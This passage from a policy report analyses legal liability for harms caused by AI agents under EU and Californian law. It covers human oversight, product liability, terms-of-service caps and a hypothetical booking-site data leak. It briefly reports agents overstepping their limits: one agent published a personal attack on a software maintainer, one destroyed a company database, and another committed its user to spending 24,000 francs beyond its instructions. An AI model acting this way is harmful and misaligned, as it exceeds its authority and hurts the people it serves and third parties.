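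Whether to require an expert inspection depends on the stakes. After the automatic test and the owner's check, 1.25% of sites still have a serious error. A $500 inspection that catches 90% of these is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $44,000. If the owner skips the check, the threshold falls to about $22,000. If the expert catches only 44% of errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, it rises to about $91,000 even with the owner's check. Mandatory approval could make sense for a clinic's patient records, but it would be a poor rule to impose on every small shop.

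An expert who approves 50 sites a day can also end up taking the blame for failures they had little chance to catch. The requirement would need to specify how much time and access the expert gets, or it would repeat the problem that Green found in government.

### When nobody seems to be in control

The case for making developers pay is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't add a test to copies people already have, and if it gives the model away, it can't charge more to cover the cost of leaks. A shop owner who runs such a model takes on much of the developer's role without gaining a developer's knowledge.

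Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on a wider version of this problem. Rajagopalan argues that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human in that position. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help, because there would still be nobody to question.

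Usually, though, somebody started the agent. Yao describes an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and hadn't read the post. Such an operator could be held legally responsible if they can be identified and can pay.

The company that hosts the booking site may be able to prevent the harm at the next-lowest cost. Before the site goes online, the host can try to open every page without logging in, whichever model wrote the code, and it can add the cost of this check to its monthly fee. However, some customers will dislike having their sites inspected, and they could move to a host that doesn't do it.

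## What the law requires of each party

As of December 2026, EU and Californian law give developers, deployers and users duties relevant to the booking site, but neither specifically requires a host to run that check. Some of those duties help only if someone involved can judge the agent's work.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on oversight cover only high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing (Annex III). The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, roughly the developer, and the deployer.

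The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current wording, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

This list is similar to Passi and Singh's four conditions: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. But the article does not require providers to measure how many errors typical overseers find, which is the sort of evidence Green wanted before anyone relies on human review.

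The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. A company with no such person would have to train one, hire one or do without the system. Of the rules discussed here, this one deals most directly with the problem of users who cannot judge an agent's work.

Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. Warnings didn't stop the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study from following the AI's wrong verdicts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

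Article 4, on AI literacy, covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. It used to require them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support" staff literacy, without requiring them to guarantee any particular level. According to its preamble, the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

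| Rule | Who must act | Applies from | What it expects of the overseer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Can judge the output, given suitable tools |
| Article 26, competent overseers | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same dates | Has the competence for the job |
| Article 4, AI literacy | Every provider and deployer | 2 February 2025, in softer form since 27 July 2026 | No particular level |

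The omnibus delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Agents often have their underlying model replaced with a newer one, and it isn't clear whether that would count as a significant change.

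### Which agents fall outside the high-risk rules

Most everyday agents fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, so an agent is high-risk only if its use is. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, an agent that summarises internal documents may be subject to few requirements under the Act, while one that screens job applicants may be high-risk. A coding agent that builds a booking site is normally not high-risk, even if the site stores many phone numbers.

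What the agent builds can still be high-risk. The staff-attrition model from the earlier study would be, if an employer used it to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Annex III's exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks wouldn't apply, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk within the listed areas, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The designers who handed in leaky notebooks would then have needed a competent overseer, and their employer would have taken on a provider's duties for a model that none of them could explain.

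A user may also be able to move an agent into the high-risk class with a single prompt. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A manager who connects a document summariser to the hiring records and asks it to rank applicants might take on those duties without knowing it.

The original provider normally has to help the new one by supplying documentation and explaining known failures. Under the omnibus wording, it owes no such help if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer who writes this exclusion into its terms therefore leaves the manager with duties they can't fulfil alone. However, Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines don't let a provider escape the high-risk class merely by excluding high-risk uses in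 its terms of service. How the two rules fit together will depend partly on the final guidelines.

People who use an agent at home have no duties as deployers, because the Act's definition of a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, excludes "personal non-professional activity". Nobody has to appoint a competent overseer for them, either. The shop owner is a deployer because she uses the agent for business. But Article 4 concerns staff and others who work on the deployer's behalf, so an owner who works alone seems to have no duty to train anyone.

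Other EU laws apply regardless of the risk class. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that providers of agents face at the same time, including data protection law (the GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act and the new rules on product liability.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that consumers in the EU have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, and that the EU updated the rules in 2024. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were not at fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

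Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider the needs of its intended users. A developer that advertises its agent to people who can't code should therefore have difficulty arguing that they ought to have read the code. The directive's preamble adds that a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, and a developer might argue that clicking "allow" on a request to delete files counts as fault. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

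The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes the defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
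- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

These rules would help when only an engineer can interpret the trace, but they would help less with a silent defect, because the claimant first has to find out that something went wrong.

The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if it is also used privately. Its preamble excludes claims based solely on financial loss or a breach of privacy.

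If an agent wiped a family's photos, the family could claim compensation. The loss of Lemkin's company database would not have qualified, because the data was professional, and neither would the 24,000 francs that an agent committed Heyneman to spend in Davos. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes a company that sells an agent under its own brand as liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

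Claimants will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), which may matter to home users. Januschewsky, who builds apps with Claude Code in Austria, thinks the new liability matters more than the AI Act to small firms that make software. A shop owner who sold copies of their booking site to other shops would be in the same position as those firms, as the manufacturer of software they can't read.

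A directive takes effect through national laws, and not all of these are ready. Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and lets consumers claim for lost data, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's draft was open for consultation until 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that parliament still had no government bill.

Until Austria transposes the directive, a consumer there can't simply sue a company under it, because an untransposed directive doesn't bind private parties. Austrian courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out may have a claim against the state.

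### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

The Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, for claims that depend on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. This could have helped people claim for losses that product liability doesn't cover, such as those from discrimination.

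Some members of the European Parliament now want to revive the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Social Democrat, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about new rules. For now, each country's ordinary negligence law governs claims based on fault.

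### California's ban on blaming the AI

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", prevents both the developer and the shop owner from arguing that the agent did it. But section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which now contains the rule, still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or about someone else's share of the fault. For example, the owner can argue that they had no way of knowing the agent would do it.

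The underlying duty predates AB 316. Everyone in California is responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", except as far as the injured person brought the harm on themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill quotes this rule. AB 316 doesn't define ordinary care for a person who delegates work they can't check. Courts will have to decide that case by case, and they could require anything from reading about common risks to hiring a developer.

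### The proposed AI LEAD Act

A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would go further. It would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. The act would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, which the firm thinks may be unfair.

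Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill would also restrict unconscionable liability waivers, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. Companies often don't have to warn about obvious dangers, but the bill would treat risks to users under 18 as likely not to be "open and obvious". An adult shop owner would not be covered by that provision, and would have to argue that an exposed database is no more obvious to them than to a teenager.

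Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It gained cosponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk still lists it as introduced, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not include it among enacted laws in June. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Courts have begun to apply existing product law to AI. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let a family's claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, and treated its app as a product where the claims concerned the app's design. The ruling was preliminary and the case concerned a teenager's death, so it offers little guidance on a leaked list of phone numbers.

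### Contracts that an agent makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every U.S. state except New York has adopted, sets rules for contracts made by "electronic agents." Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what it did. A person who uses an agent to shop can therefore be bound by an order they never saw.

The drafters were thinking mainly of programs that follow fixed rules, such as automatic ordering systems. They foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. The law is still unsettled on what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions, as Heyneman's did. A human agent can bind an employer by appearing to have authority, but an AI isn't an agent in that legal sense.

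Under the act, someone who makes an error in another party's automated system, such as typing 100 instead of 10, can cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. This protection doesn't cover mistakes by the person's own agent, which are the mistakes a delegating user most needs to undo.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

In 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance for businesses that use AI agents with their customers. A business is responsible for what its agent does, much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance protects customers without requiring them to recognise the agent's mistakes, but it offers less protection to someone whose own agent performs badly.

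A consumer in Britain would rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a trader providing a service to use reasonable care and skill. The trader can't contract out of this duty. It is unclear whether software alone counts as a product under Britain's older product liability law. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the question.

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket right away and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out discounts after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

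Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer by following a link, which took no special skill, but the tribunal didn't require that. By the same reasoning, a person who could not have checked at all should have an even stronger case. But Moffatt was a customer dealing with the airline's chatbot, whereas the owner in the booking-site case is in a position closer to Air Canada's, because customers trusted the owner's website. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

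### What the terms of service ask of users

Developers' terms tend to make users responsible for checking the agent's work, which the earlier experiments found they do badly. OpenAI's consumer terms in force in 2025 required users to check output for accuracy before using it, with human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's terms, users were not to rely on outputs or the agent's actions without independently confirming them. Neither company's terms made an exception for users who lack the skill to do this.

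Both companies also capped what they would pay. OpenAI's limit was the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever was more, and Anthropic used the same rule but with six months. A shop owner with a $20 monthly subscription could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, about 1% of the $20,000 loss in the earlier examples. Banks that offer agents can be just as strict. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the customer.

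How much of this survives depends on who the user is and what they lost:

| Claim | Do the exclusions stand? |
| --- | --- |
| EU claim under the Product Liability Directive | No. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability |
| EU consumer's claim that the service was faulty | Mostly not. Unfair standard terms don't bind consumers, who also have a right to a service that works as they can reasonably expect |
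| EU business's contract claim | Often, though this varies by country. German courts, for example, also review standard terms between businesses |
| Californian user's claim for ordinary carelessness | Often, but not for fraud or deliberate harm, and courts may refuse to enforce an unconscionable term |
| Claim by the shop's customers | The terms don't affect them, because they never agreed to them |

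Consumer law gives the most protection to people who use an agent at home. A shop owner usually counts as a business, however little they know about software. EU consumer law entitles consumers to have a faulty digital service put right, but it is not settled whether a flaw in a website counts as a fault in the agent that built it.

### The booking site under EU and Californian law

Suppose strangers copy the names, phone numbers and past visits of 200 customers. The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act don't apply, because neither the agent nor the site is high-risk. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't compensate a breach of privacy alone, so the customers can use it against the developer only if the leak leads to harm it does cover, such as an attack by a stalker who found a customer's address. It is also unclear whether the site counts as the developer's product, because the directive's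 preamble excludes "mere source code", which is roughly what the agent delivered.

The customers' main claim is against the shop owner under the GDPR. The owner is the "controller" because they decide why and how the shop uses the records. A controller must protect personal data with security that suits the risk, and this duty applies even if the controller can't program. In 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

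In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested compensation of about €100 per person for merely losing control of their data. If all 200 customers claimed that amount, the total would be €20,000. The owner must also report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

In California, the same leak might cost the owner nothing. The state's main privacy law, which sets fixed damages for data breaches, applies only to companies that have large revenues, hold very large numbers of customers' records, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A separate statute requires businesses of any size to keep personal information reasonably secure, but it covers only records that combine a name with something more sensitive, such as a bank login or medical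 details. It would cover a physiotherapist's list of patients and their injuries, but not a hairdresser's list of names and phone numbers, so the hairdresser would not have to notify customers of a leak.

The hairdresser's customers would have to sue for negligence and show that the owner or the developer failed to take ordinary care. The customers would also have to show that they suffered a harm the court will compensate, and California's courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss between strangers. AB 316 removes only one defence, so the customers may still be unable to bring a case.

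| Question | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the owner's lack of skill excuse them? | Not from the duty to secure the records. Unsettled: whether relying on the agent's own security check could ever be enough | Unsettled: what ordinary care means for someone who can't check the site |
| Can customers claim from the owner? | Yes, if they show actual damage, which can include distress | Difficult for names and phone numbers, easier for medical details |
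| Can customers claim from the developer? | Not under the Product Liability Directive for lost privacy alone. Unsettled: national negligence law | Unsettled: whether the developer owed them a duty. It can't blame the agent's autonomy |
| Can the owner pass the cost to the developer? | Through the contract, subject to its cap. Unsettled: whether national law upholds the cap | Through the contract, subject to its cap, unless a court finds the cap unconscionable |

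If the host stores the records for the owner, it has its own duties under the GDPR, including keeping the records secure. It is responsible for the security of its servers, but courts have not yet decided whether it must also notice that a customer's website lets anyone access records.
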